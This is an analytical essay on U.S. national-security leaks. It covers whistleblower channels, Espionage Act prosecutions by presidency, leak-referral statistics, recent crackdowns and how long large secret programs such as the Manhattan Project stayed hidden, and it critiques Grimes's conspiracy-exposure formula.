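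### Safety valve or trap?

Supporters of the channels think a person who gets a fair hearing has less reason to call a reporter, and the agency can correct its mistake in private. Critics think the channels can reveal to an agency which employees object to its programs. When those employees suffer for it, their colleagues learn not to report. Drake's lawyer calls the system "an abject failure".

Both effects could be real, and they need not lead to the same number of leaks. A colleague who sees a complaint go badly might leak, but might also say nothing. The Amsterdam experiment and the rarity of leaks both suggest that silence is more common. A bad channel could therefore fail as oversight and still cause few leaks.

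Lawful channels do not stop everyone from leaking, but the leakers' histories can't show how many other people got a fair hearing and never leaked. Jeffrey Sterling went to Senate staff and Drake to an inspector general, each before the disclosures that led to his prosecution. Snowden says he raised concerns with colleagues and superiors, but the only message the NSA released was a question to its lawyers about which laws take precedence.

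Following people who complain and counting how many leak would take too long. Even if these people were a thousand times as likely to leak as others with Top Secret clearances, researchers who followed 1,000 of them for ten years would expect only two or three known leakers. That would be too few to compare people whose complaints succeeded with people whose complaints failed.

Contractors were not protected until 2018, which allows something closer to an experiment. If protection prevents leaks, contractors should have leaked disproportionately often before then. They made up about a third of the Top Secret workforce and four of the 12 known leakers from that period, the share to expect if protection made no difference. They were four of the seven undisputed cases, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 17 percent of the time. Both alleged leakers since 2018 were contractors.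 Better protection should have lowered the contractors' share, but two cases are far too few to mean much.

Gabbard's referral of the Ukraine whistleblower may be a better test, because every intelligence employee could have heard about it. If complaints to intelligence inspectors general fall after April 2026 and leaks rise, people are probably leaking instead of complaining, but if leaks do not rise, the referral has mostly led people to keep quiet. Leaks are hard to count, though, and a faster answer would come from an anonymous yearly survey of cleared employees on whom they would tell about a serious abuse and whether they had ever kept quiet about one.

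## Do crackdowns make leaks rarer over time?

The 2013 commenter correctly noted that the government had begun to punish leakers more aggressively, and expected leaks to become rarer as a result. In May 2013, Mother Jones' *The Obama Administration Has a Long Record of Prosecuting Leakers* counted six current and former officials whom the Obama administration had indicted under the Espionage Act over leaks, twice as many as all earlier administrations combined. Federal agents had also secretly seized two months of the Associated Press's phone records. Snowden's leak came a month later, and the count had reached seven by August, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *11 who leaked to news media ... and faced espionage charges*. A Justice Department spokesman said the government "does not target whistleblowers", as Civil Beat's *Charting Obama's Crackdown on National Security Leaks*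 (2013) reported, but the department applied the term only to people who complain through official channels.

The decline the commenter expected is not visible in the 13 years since then. It may still have happened, because prosecutions affect how many leakers the public hears about as well as how many people leak.

### What prosecutors must prove

No single law makes it a crime to disclose classified information of every kind, as Mulligan and Elsea (2023) explain in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*. Prosecutors mostly use section 793 of the Espionage Act. To convict a cleared person of leaking under it, they must prove that:

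- the information related to the national defense, a phrase the Supreme Court read broadly in 1941;
- the defendant gave it to someone who was not entitled to receive it;
- the defendant did so willfully, which generally means knowing that it was illegal;
- if the defendant passed on information by word of mouth and not in a document, they had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

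Each offense carries up to ten years in prison. Spies fall under section 794, which covers disclosures to foreign governments and allows life imprisonment or, in some cases, death.

Section 793 does not mention classified information. Section 798, added in 1950, does, but it covers only certain kinds, such as information about codes and intercepted communications. Rottman and colleagues point out that Congress has never defined classified information by law and that the executive branch created the classification system. In theory, then, someone could leak a classified document without violating section 793. Courts have required prosecutors to show that the government kept the information closely held and that its release could do damage. In practice, a classification marking is strong evidence of both, and judges rarely second-guess it.

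None of these elements depends on why the person leaked. In the 1980s, Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet naval vessel to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. He argued that he had wanted Americans to see the Soviet threat and support a larger defense budget. The government argued that he had wanted money and a job at the magazine. An appeals court held that he was guilty either way, because he knew the photographs were secret, and that the First Amendment did not protect him.

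In 2006, one judge read the law more generously in the case of the two pro-Israel lobbyists who had received information from Lawrence Franklin. The ruling required prosecutors to prove a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government. Many people who leaked for reasons of conscience could have used that requirement in their defense. But the judges in the Drake and Kiriakou cases declined to apply such a test, and according to Mulligan and Elsea, no court has ever acquitted anyone because the public interest justified a leak.

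The argument for this rule is that millions of people hold clearances, and each knows only some of the relevant facts. If a sincere belief were enough for an acquittal, any of them could release a secret on their own judgment. The argument against the rule is that officials can classify evidence of their own wrongdoing, and the jury then cannot consider that wrongdoing. A defense limited to disclosures of serious abuses would answer much of the argument for the rule, but Congress has not created one.

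Motive can still influence whether prosecutors bring charges and how long a sentence a judge imposes. The judge in Drake's case called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable" and declined to fine him.

### Prosecutions by presidency

Counts of leak prosecutions differ because some include people who leaked tax records or lied to investigators. A later Reporters Committee survey, *US Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media*, counts 17 prosecutions of journalists' sources since 2009. The Intercept's *The Espionage Act Is Again Deployed Against a Government Official* (2019) reports that the first Trump administration had prosecuted seven government employees by October 2019, four of them under the Espionage Act.

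The table below is narrower, covering only people charged over disclosing national security secrets to the press, whatever their motive. It lists each person under the president in office when prosecutors brought the charge. It includes Franklin because most tallies do, though he talked to lobbyists and a diplomat.

| President | People charged | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 2 | Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo: case dismissed over government misconduct |
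| Reagan | 1 | Samuel Morison: 2 years, later pardoned |
| George W. Bush | 1 | Lawrence Franklin: almost 13 years, later cut to 10 months' confinement |
| Obama | 8 | Chelsea Manning: 35 years, commuted after about 7; Donald Sachtleben: 43 months; Jeffrey Sterling: 42 months; John Kiriakou: 30 months; Shamai Leibowitz: 20 months; Stephen Kim: 13 months; Thomas Drake: probation; Edward Snowden: never tried, lives in Russia |
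| Trump, first term | 5 | Joshua Schulte: 40 years, partly for other crimes; Reality Winner: 63 months; Terry Albury: 48 months; Daniel Hale: 45 months; Henry Kyle Frese: 30 months |
| Biden | None known | Jack Teixeira (15 years) and Asif Rahman (37 months) leaked documents that spread online |
| Trump, second term | At least 4 | Aurelio Perez-Lugones, Courtney Williams, James Comey and Ian Brinksman: charges only |

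Prison sentences got longer as the number of cases grew. Excluding Manning's court-martial, Schulte's mixed conviction and Drake's probation, the average term rose from about two and a half years for people charged under Obama to almost four for those charged in Trump's first term. Still, nobody in this group received more than five and a quarter years.

Rank also seems to affect how severely leakers are punished. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, gave his biographer notebooks containing classified information. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2015 and received probation and a fine. Winner, a 25-year-old contractor when she was arrested, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for leaking one report.

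### Why governments tolerate most leaks

Even after the increase, prosecutions remain rare. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, put the total at about a dozen in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, and asked why presidents who denounce leaks punish so few of them.

The usual answer is that leakers are hard to identify and that a trial could expose more secrets. Pozen, a law professor who had worked at the State Department, thought these obstacles were real but not a full explanation. He interviewed about two dozen current and former officials and asked a dozen agencies for their records on leak inquiries. He concluded that the government could stop many more leaks if it wanted to, and that powerful people inside it benefit from letting them continue.

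Officials also disclose secrets with authorization, to test an idea or build support for a policy, and Pozen calls these disclosures "plants". "Pleaks" fall between plants and true leaks, because the official has some permission to talk, but not clear permission. If the government punished every true leak, readers could infer that any unpunished disclosure was a plant, and would trust it less. Tolerating some real leaks, he argues, therefore keeps plants believable. It also calms critics of secrecy in Congress and the press, and makes up for the government's habit of classifying too much. Officials limit leaking mostly through informal sanctions.

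In a reply, the political scientist Sagar (2013) doubted that anyone could judge the overall effects of this arrangement, since much of the harm from leaks is secret. That objection is more about whether tolerating leaks is wise than about whether it happens.

If Pozen is right, a crackdown is unlikely to eliminate leaks, because the White House depends on a steady supply of them. But an administration could punish junior dissenters severely while leaving senior officials free to talk. A contractor's leak of conscience might help disguise planted leaks, but it rarely serves anyone powerful. So under Pozen's theory, the kind of leak the commenter was counting could become rarer even if the total number of leaks stayed the same.

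### What leak referrals measure

When an agency thinks someone has illegally disclosed classified information, it can send the Justice Department a leak referral, also called a crimes report. The yearly totals come mostly from records requests by the Federation of American Scientists, which published the figures for 2009 through 2018. The 2019 figure comes from the Project On Government Oversight's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*, and the 2020 figure comes from a Justice Department letter. Totals for later years do not seem to be public.

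| Year | Referrals | Year | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 | 2015 | 18 |
| 2010 | 33 | 2016 | 37 |
| 2011 | 41 | 2017 | 120 |
| 2012 | 46 | 2018 | 88 |
| 2013 | 55 | 2019 | 71 |
| 2014 | 41 | 2020 | 55 |

That makes 649 referrals in 12 years. In the same period the government charged 13 people listed in the table of prosecutions, or about one for every 50 referrals. The comparison is rough because one leaker can cause several referrals and some of the cases began before 2009. The Intercept (2021) reported that very few referrals even lead to a suspect.

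The series doesn't clearly show that crackdowns deter leaks. Referrals fell by two-thirds in the two years after the 2013 peak, and by more than half between 2017 and 2020, after the Trump administration began prosecuting. These declines are too large to be chance if referrals are independent events. But agencies often launch a crackdown because leaks have surged, and some decline is likely after a surge whatever the government does. The first decline also didn't last, and by 2017 referrals were more than six times the 2015 figure.

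A more basic problem is that referrals count only the leaks that agencies choose to report. Suppose 200 leaks happen every year. If agencies report a fifth of them one year and three-fifths the next, referrals triple from 40 to 120 even though the number of leaks hasn't changed. ClearanceJobs' *Criminal Leaks of Classified Information Surge in Recent Years* (2019) warned against reading the actual increase in referrals as proof of more leaks. The Project On Government Oversight found that the CIA accounted for much of the increase, and that many referrals concerned leaks that were already months or years old.

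A remark by Jeff Sessions, Trump's first attorney general, supports the same conclusion. In August 2017 he said that the administration's first six months had brought as many referrals as the previous three years, according to The Washington Times (2017). Those three years had 96 referrals, so if his comparison was exact, only about 24 of 2017's 120 referrals came outside those six months. Leaking may have surged and then collapsed, but a burst of reporting under a president who was demanding action against leakers would produce the same figures.

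### The crackdown of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has relied on more than prosecutions. In the spring of 2025 the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI used polygraphs to look for people who had talked to reporters. In April Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a Biden-era policy that had barred prosecutors, with narrow exceptions, from using subpoenas or warrants to get journalists' records. That August Tulsi Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicizing or leaking intelligence. Courts give the executive branch almost complete freedom to revoke clearances, so this punishment is much quicker and easier to impose than a prison term.

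In January 2026 FBI agents investigating Perez-Lugones searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone, computers and watch. Such searches are extremely unusual in leak cases. A magistrate judge temporarily barred the government from examining the devices, but the search could still frighten other people who had talked to her.

Three more people have faced Espionage Act charges since then. The first was Courtney Williams, who supported Delta Force, an elite Army commando unit, until 2016. Prosecutors allege that she gave classified information to a journalist between 2022 and 2025, in more than ten hours of calls, over 180 messages and ten batches of documents. The Los Angeles Times' *An Army veteran is charged with sharing classified details* (2026) reports that the dates and details match the work of Seth Harp, whose book and *Politico* article described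 sexual harassment and discrimination in the unit. Williams says she shared no classified material. Harp calls her a whistleblower and says former Delta Force members discuss defense secrets on podcasts all the time without being charged.

An FBI official called the case a "stark warning" to everyone who holds or has held a clearance (Sampson, 2026, *Former Army employee charged with leaking classified information to journalist*). Williams had allowed Harp to name her, so she cannot have been relying on anonymity. Prosecutors quote a message in which she told her mother she feared arrest, according to CBS News' *Ex-Army employee charged with leaking classified military information to reporter*. She sent it after the book came out, so it doesn't show whether she understood the risk when she began talking.

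The October charges against Brinksman and Comey have little in common. Prosecutors allege that Brinksman opened reports unrelated to his CIA work, starting in March 2026. According to Gosztola, the articles based on them appeared between March 11 and October 5. The FBI arrested him on October 23, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). If the allegations are true, neither the search of Natanson's home nor the arrest of Williams in April deterred him. He was also arrested much sooner after his alleged leaks than Hale, who was arrested five years after his. But Reality Winner was arrested even faster in 2017, so this may not mean that investigators have generally become quicker.

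Comey's case concerns a disclosure on October 5, 2016, which prosecutors say someone other than Comey made to a reporter. His lawyers say two earlier investigations found no grounds for charges, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Prosecutors filed the new charges exactly ten years after the disclosure, without going to a grand jury. Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith argues that the law required a grand jury indictment by that date, as Burris reports in *'Obviously a sham'*. In early November 2026, a judge was still considering whether to dismiss the case.

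If officials conclude that prosecutors target people for being the president's enemies, the case may do little to deter anyone else from leaking. It may also frighten people who have leaked nothing, which would not reduce leaks.

### How punishment could change the number of leaks

Criminologists separate the certainty of punishment from its severity. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found good evidence that people commit fewer crimes when they think they are more likely to be caught, but little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences has much effect. Severity can matter when the increase is very large. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for another felony, cut arrests in that group by 17 to 20 percent. This research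 is mostly about ordinary crime, and people with clearances have more to lose from an arrest than most burglars do.

The figures on referrals and sentences show that the threat of prison is weak on average. If one leak in 50 leads to a prison term of about three years, the expected punishment is roughly three weeks. The government could double it by doubling either sentences or the share of leakers it catches, and Nagin's findings suggest that catching more leakers would deter more. But the risk varies widely. Nobody faced charges over the 2005 *New York Times* story on warrantless wiretapping, although nearly a dozen people had contributed to it. A contractor who takes documents from a closely monitored network runs a much higher risk. Potential leakers don't know the real odds but have heard of Winner and Manning, which is presumably why officials publicize arrests.

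An investigation can deter people even if it never leads to charges, because the suspect may pay heavy legal fees and lose a career, as The Intercept (2021) noted. Polygraphs and revoked clearances probably work the same way. They should most deter officials who talk to reporters casually and expect to keep their jobs.

A crackdown could also increase leaks. Employees who see colleagues punished for lawful complaints may stop trusting official channels and go to a reporter instead, though many would probably keep quiet. Harsh punishment might lead to fewer but larger leaks, because someone who expects to go to prison for disclosing one document risks little more by disclosing thousands. There is no sign of that so far, since the known leaks motivated by conscience after Snowden's have been much smaller than his.

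Dissenters may leave an agency that becomes hostile to them. Their departure reduces the number of potential leakers inside, but they take their knowledge with them. Williams allegedly began leaking six years after she left, and Sterling and Kiriakou were also former employees when they made the disclosures that led to charges.

Politics can outweigh all these effects. When career officials distrust a president, more of them may leak, and the president has more reason to order agencies to report leaks. Leaks, referrals and prosecutions could then rise together without any causing the others. The Intercept reported in 2021 that most of the leaks prosecuted under Trump concerned the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. An administration that trusted its staff more might have had fewer leaks without a crackdown.

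### Was the 2013 prediction right?

The best available test compares known ethics-driven leakers before and after the summer of 2013. The earlier list has 14 known or alleged leakers. If Harp is right about Williams's motive, she belongs on it as another disputed case, which brings the total to 15.

| Period | Known or alleged leakers | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 to June 2013 | 9 | 0.44 |
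| January 2003 to June 2013 only | 9 | 0.86 |
| July 2013 to 2026 | 6 | 0.44 |

The rate is the same as it was over the two decades the commenter was writing about, but about half what it was in the last of those decades. Neither comparison is clearly better, because the list has no cases from 1993 to 2002 and then a cluster.

Even the fall from 0.86 to 0.44 could be chance. If the true rate had stayed the same since 2003, the cases would still be split at least this unevenly toward the earlier years about 16 percent of the time. The later rate also depends on whether Rahman, a CIA analyst who leaked documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, acted from conscience. If he did, the later rate rises to 0.52, which is higher than the rate since 1993.

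A simpler example shows how little such small numbers can prove. Suppose there are eight leaks in one decade and four in the next. If leaks happen independently at a constant average rate λ per decade, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k leaks:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ k!

With an average of six leaks per decade, a decade has eight or more about 26 percent of the time and four or fewer about 29 percent of the time, so neither decade is unusual. If each of the 12 leaks was equally likely to fall in either decade, four or fewer would fall in the second about 19 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the underlying rate runs from a fall of 89 percent to a rise of 87 percent, so these counts are compatible with a crackdown that nearly ended leaks or one that nearly doubled them.

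Even many more cases would not show whether crackdowns make leaks rarer, because a crackdown can also change the share of leakers who become known. If a crackdown doubled that share while the number of known cases stayed level, leaking would have fallen by half, and the commenter would be right.

The Biden years suggest that enforcement affects the count. The administration restricted access to journalists' records and is not known to have charged anyone with leaking secrets to the press. If fear of prosecution were the main deterrent, leaks of conscience should have become more common. Yet Williams is the only person on the list who allegedly began leaking in those years, and prosecutors charged her only after Trump returned to office. Either leniency did not encourage leaks, or the leakers of those years have stayed anonymous.

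The crackdown is therefore not a good reason to assume a lower leak rate in the coming decade than in the past. Deterrence probably keeps some casual sources from talking, but the known record shows no clear sign that it has reduced leaks by people who think they are exposing a wrong.

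## How long have large secret programs stayed secret?

When thousands of people work on one secret program, historians can later find out how long it stayed secret and who learned of it first. Rival governments and the public sometimes find out decades apart. Counting the known leakers of conscience does not show how long any one secret lasts, because they exposed many unrelated secrets.

### Four large programs

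The table compares the Manhattan Project and the NSA's warrantless surveillance with Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, and Biopreparat, a Soviet organization that developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian drug research organization.

| Program | Staff at peak | Who knew the purpose | Foreign government found out | Public found out | Years hidden from the public |
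|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 contractor employees | Officials and top scientists | During the war (Soviet Union) | August 1945 | 3 |
| Bletchley Park | About 9,000 | Unknown; most knew only their own task | During the war (Soviet Union) | 1974 | 35 |
| Biopreparat | About 30,000 | Unknown | 1989 (Britain) | 1992 | 18 |
| NSA warrantless surveillance | Unknown | 3,033 people cleared by January 2007 | No known case | December 2005 | 4 |

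The Manhattan Project had far more potential leakers than its peak size suggests, because workers kept leaving. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts the peak workforce at 125,310, in June 1944; other counts reach about 129,000. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workers left every month, and most of them quit. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at more than 500,000 over five years.

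Most of the half a million people who worked on the Manhattan Project never knew its secret, so they can't be said to have kept it. Only project officials and top scientists understood what the work was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*. Nobody seems to have counted them, but Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand employees at most.

People who knew a little about the Manhattan Project talked fairly often. Counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached someone not entitled to it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, which draws on the project's declassified official history. Most cases were loose talk, and agents usually just reprimanded and warned the offender. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached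 about the devastating energy in uranium 235, alarming investigators, who traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

If the 1,500 cases arose over two or three years in a workforce averaging 100,000, there were five to eight cases per thousand workers each year. That is tens of thousands of times the rate of known leaks of conscience among people with Top Secret clearances. The gap is so large because wartime agents followed up every careless remark, and almost none of the remarks reached the public. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a guarded town in New Mexico where J. Robert Oppenheimer directed secret research, but censors kept the story from spreading and the project stayed secret.

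The project was much worse at keeping its secret from the Soviet Union. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test in 1949. Moscow knew about the project before Harry Truman did. Officials briefed him only after he became president in April 1945. British and American investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949.

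The American public learned of the bomb when the government used and announced it. Five days after Hiroshima, the government released a long technical account, the Smyth Report. The three years in the table are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much longer the secret would have lasted if officials had wanted to keep it.

Bletchley Park's secret lasted longest. Its staff read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and Germany never found out. John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union in 1942 and 1943. The British public learned the story in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Polish and French writers had already told parts of it, with little effect in Britain.

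Biopreparat stayed secret for 15 years, until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments raised the matter with Moscow privately, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged an illegal weapons program in 1992. An accident had nearly exposed the wider program in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

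The NSA's surveillance program is the only one of the four with a good count of the people who knew about it. President Bush authorized the program after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It intercepted international calls and emails and collected records of communications in bulk. According to a 2009 draft report by the NSA Inspector General, the agency had cleared more than 190 people within the first 30 days, more than 500 by June 2002 and 3,033 by January 2007. The last figure includes 1,936 people at the NSA, and most of the others worked at the FBI or CIA. It also includes people cleared after the program became public, so fewer than 3,033 knew about it before then.

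The White House limited access so tightly that it refused to let the NSA's inspector general read the original legal opinion. People outside the group still learned of the secret. Thomas Tamm worked in the Justice Department office that prepared applications for intelligence wiretaps, where only the head was cleared for the program until March 2004. Tamm noticed that some cases were being routed unusually and worked out that something secret was the reason.

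*The New York Times* had much of the story by late 2004 but held it for about a year at the administration's request. The article it published in December 2005 covered the wiretapping, not the bulk collection, and said only that the number of domestic targets might have reached the thousands. As Sanchez noted, the inspector general's report later showed that the NSA had targeted 37,644 phone numbers and email addresses and believed that 3,018 of them belonged to Americans. *The Guardian* published that report in June 2013, from Snowden's files. The program therefore stayed secret for about three years before reporters learned of it, four before the public did, and almost 12 before the public could see its full extent.

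In three of the four cases, a foreign government found out before the public did. A government that receives a stolen secret has reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting the spy. Censorship also helped. The Manhattan Project ran under wartime controls on the press, and Biopreparat under a dictatorship. But Bletchley Park's secret lasted 35 years, 29 of them in peacetime Britain, which had a free press and a strict official secrets law.

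### A formula for the life of a secret

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), Grimes, a physicist then at Oxford, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that the conspiracies alleged in popular theories, such as a faked moon landing, would involve too many people to stay secret.

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a chance p of exposing it in any one year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that one of them does not expose it that year is 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is:

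φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the number of failures to expect per year. If failures happen at random at that steady rate, the chance that the secret is out by year t is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. Setting L to one half and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ t)^(1/N)

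One of the scandals was PRISM, the NSA program that Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes used the NSA's whole staff, about 30,000 people, in the calculation. Dividing ln 2 by 6 gives 0.1155, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.8845. The 30,000th root of 0.8845 is about 0.9999959, so p is about 4.1 in a million.

Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama without properly treating them. The study began in 1932, but Grimes counted only the 25 years from 1947, when penicillin was already a proven cure, to 1972, when Peter Buxtun exposed the study. The third was the FBI laboratory, where Frederic Whitehurst spent years writing to his superiors about unsound forensic tests before the problems became public. The last column of the table below shows how much each estimate changes if one assumption changes.

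| Case | People | Years | p, per million | p if one assumption changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 | 41, if only 3,000 people knew |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 | 2.6, if the secret lasted 40 years |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 | 4,400, if only the 28 hair analysts count |

Grimes used the lowest estimate, 4.1 in a million, to favor the conspirators. It is still 13 to 26 times the rate of known leaks of conscience per Top Secret clearance holder. At Grimes's rate, a moon-landing hoax that included all 411,000 people working for NASA at its peak would have a 95 percent chance of coming out within 3.7 years. A group that wanted to keep the chance below 5 percent for ten years could have no more than 1,257 members.

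### Two errors in the formula

Grimes also modeled groups that shrink as members die. The curve for one group of 5,000 rose to a 38 percent chance of exposure after 29 years and then fell. That fall is impossible, because the curve shows the chance that the secret has already come out. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, by a reader of the journal (nmrqip, 2016), compares the fall to dead patients coming back to life.

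Grimes thanked the reader within hours. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with an integral that adds up the changing rate over time:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The corrected curves never fall. The results for NASA and the other conspiracy theories did not change, because they assumed groups of constant size.

Martin Robbins said that without the faulty part, what remained was a standard probability formula and numbers from three cases, with one number more than 50 times the other two. The economist Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that nobody had applied the formula to conspiracies before and that three estimates were better than none. Bauch was right on both points, but estimates that differ so much cannot establish a typical value.

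The correction did not fix a second error. Because φ is a probability, it can never exceed one, so the formula allows at most one expected failure a year, however many people know the secret. The natural rate is N times p, which has no such limit. The two rates are nearly equal for small groups but very different for large ones, as the table shows for p = 4.1 in a million.

| People who know | Failures per year, N × p | Failures per year, Grimes's φ | Years to a 95% chance of exposure, using N × p | Years to a 95% chance, using φ |
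|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 732 | 734 |
| 30,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 24 | 26 |
| 411,000 | 1.7 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 million | 41 | 1 | 0.07 | 3 |

By Grimes's formula, a secret shared by ten million people would take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. By the simpler formula L = 1 − e^(−Npt), which sets the leak rate at Np, it would take less than a month. Grimes's error understates the risk of exposure for large conspiracies, so it does not weaken the argument against them. It makes little difference for a program of a few thousand people.

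The limit also makes the results depend on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same low estimate of p but converted it to a weekly rate, which raised the limit from one failure a year to one a week. Under the weekly formula, a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees would have an even chance of being exposed within 11 weeks, compared with 37 weeks under the yearly formula. The weekly result is closer to what the formula would give without the limit.

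### Exposed cases and guessed head counts

The choice of cases is a more serious problem than the algebra. All three scandals became public, so they cannot show how many similar secrets never did. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes this objection at length, building on the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give examples of secrets that are still secret.

The bias could be large. Suppose 100 programs each have 1,000 members and run for ten years, and five are exposed, each after five years. The true rate is about 5 exposures per million person-years. Applying Grimes's method to the five exposed programs would give about 150 per million, which is 30 times too high.

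Grimes acknowledged in 2016 that using exposed cases might inflate p, his estimate of the chance that any one participant leaks in a given year. He thought his cautious choices elsewhere outweighed this, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate is also an exposed case, so using it as evidence introduces the same selection bias.

The head counts are guesses too. Grimes used the NSA's whole staff for PRISM and the current officer corps of the Public Health Service for Tuskegee, and said that both were probably much too high. A high head count lowers p, as Grimes intended. This is harmless when p is applied to everyone in another organization, but applying it to only the few people who know a secret makes the secret look much safer than it is.

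Hagen also thinks Grimes counts far too many people when applying the model, and suggests that a few hundred might have been enough to fake the moon landing. In 2021 Grimes replied to the general objection that a conspiracy could be divided into compartments. His answer was that scientists check one another's claims, so a false claim about a virus would require the cooperation of everyone able to test it. That is a good answer for public scientific claims, but not for a secret program that publishes nothing for outsiders to check.

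Another philosopher, M Dentith, objected that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Hagen thinks this objection goes too far, because all three held inside positions that let them discover the secrets. Tamm's case supports Hagen here. The relevant group is everyone in a position to discover the secret, which is larger than the official access list and harder to count.

Hagen's other main objection is that insiders can talk without exposing a secret. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, revealed that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little changed. A group that included Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial about the Tuskegee study to two national newspapers, and nothing came of it. Snowden, by contrast, had documents to prove his claims. The model's p therefore combines the chance that someone talks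 with the chance that other people believe them and care.

Tuskegee is weaker evidence against the model than Hagen suggests. Measured from 1932, the study lasted 40 years, but even at Grimes's p, 6,700 people would have about a one in three chance of keeping a secret that long. Tuskegee is also a poor test because, as Hagen notes, the researchers published their results in medical journals throughout, so the study was hardly secret.

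The assumption that insiders act independently also matters, because colleagues can share an objection. Suppose programs average one leaker each over ten years. If leakers act alone, about 63 percent of programs will have at least one. If they always leak in groups of ten from the same program, only about 10 percent will. An estimate based on the number of leakers can therefore greatly overstate how many secrets come out.

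### Testing the model on the four programs

The four programs provide a rough test of the lowest estimate of p. The table uses Grimes's formula with a constant head count.

| Program | People counted | Years until the public found out | Predicted chance of exposure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, all contractor employees | 125,310 | 3 | 70% |
| Manhattan Project, if 2,000 people knew | 2,000 | 3 | 2% |
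| Bletchley Park | 9,000 | 35 | 72% |
| Biopreparat | 30,000 | 18 | 87% |
| NSA warrantless surveillance | 3,033 | 4.2 | 5% |

Of the last three programs, the surveillance program had by far the best prospects of staying secret, yet it was exposed soonest. One such surprise could easily be luck. But if Grimes had used it to estimate p, the result would have been at least 59 in a million, more than 14 times the PRISM figure, even though the same agency ran both programs. Insiders' views on whether a program is legal and whether a war justifies it probably matter more than a moderate difference in size.

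The two Manhattan Project rows describe the same history and differ only in which people they count. Improving the formula would not help someone who doesn't know which count to use.

### Covert operations as a check

Researchers can reduce the bias toward scandals by starting with a list of secret operations and counting how many came out. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke compiled such a list for *Covert Regime Change*, using government archives to identify American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. She found 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. Because the list comes from archives, it can include operations that few people knew about at the time, but it leaves out any that remain classified.

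O'Rourke concluded that most of the operations "failed to remain covert" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2019). According to SoBrief's machine-written summary of the book, *Covert Regime Change*, someone publicly accused Washington of meddling at the time in more than 70 percent of cases. An accusation doesn't necessarily mean an operation was exposed, however, since a government facing a coup may blame the United States without evidence.

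A much smaller list, in Sharipov's (2016) master's thesis, *U.S. Covert Actions*, gives the date of the first revealing article in *The New York Times* for 16 known American operations that began between 1949 and 1981. For 13 of them, the article appeared while the president who had started the operation was still in office. For nine, it appeared in the calendar year the operation began, and for 11, by the end of the next. Only one operation, in Iraq, stayed out of the paper for more than five years, from 1960 to 1975.

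Some of these dates are questionable. The article on Iran was published in August 1953, the month of the coup, and the US government did not admit its role for decades. For Nicaragua, Sharipov gives November 1986, but American magazines were writing about the CIA's secret war there by 1982. The 16 operations were also famous enough to be listed, so the sample has some of the same bias as Grimes's.

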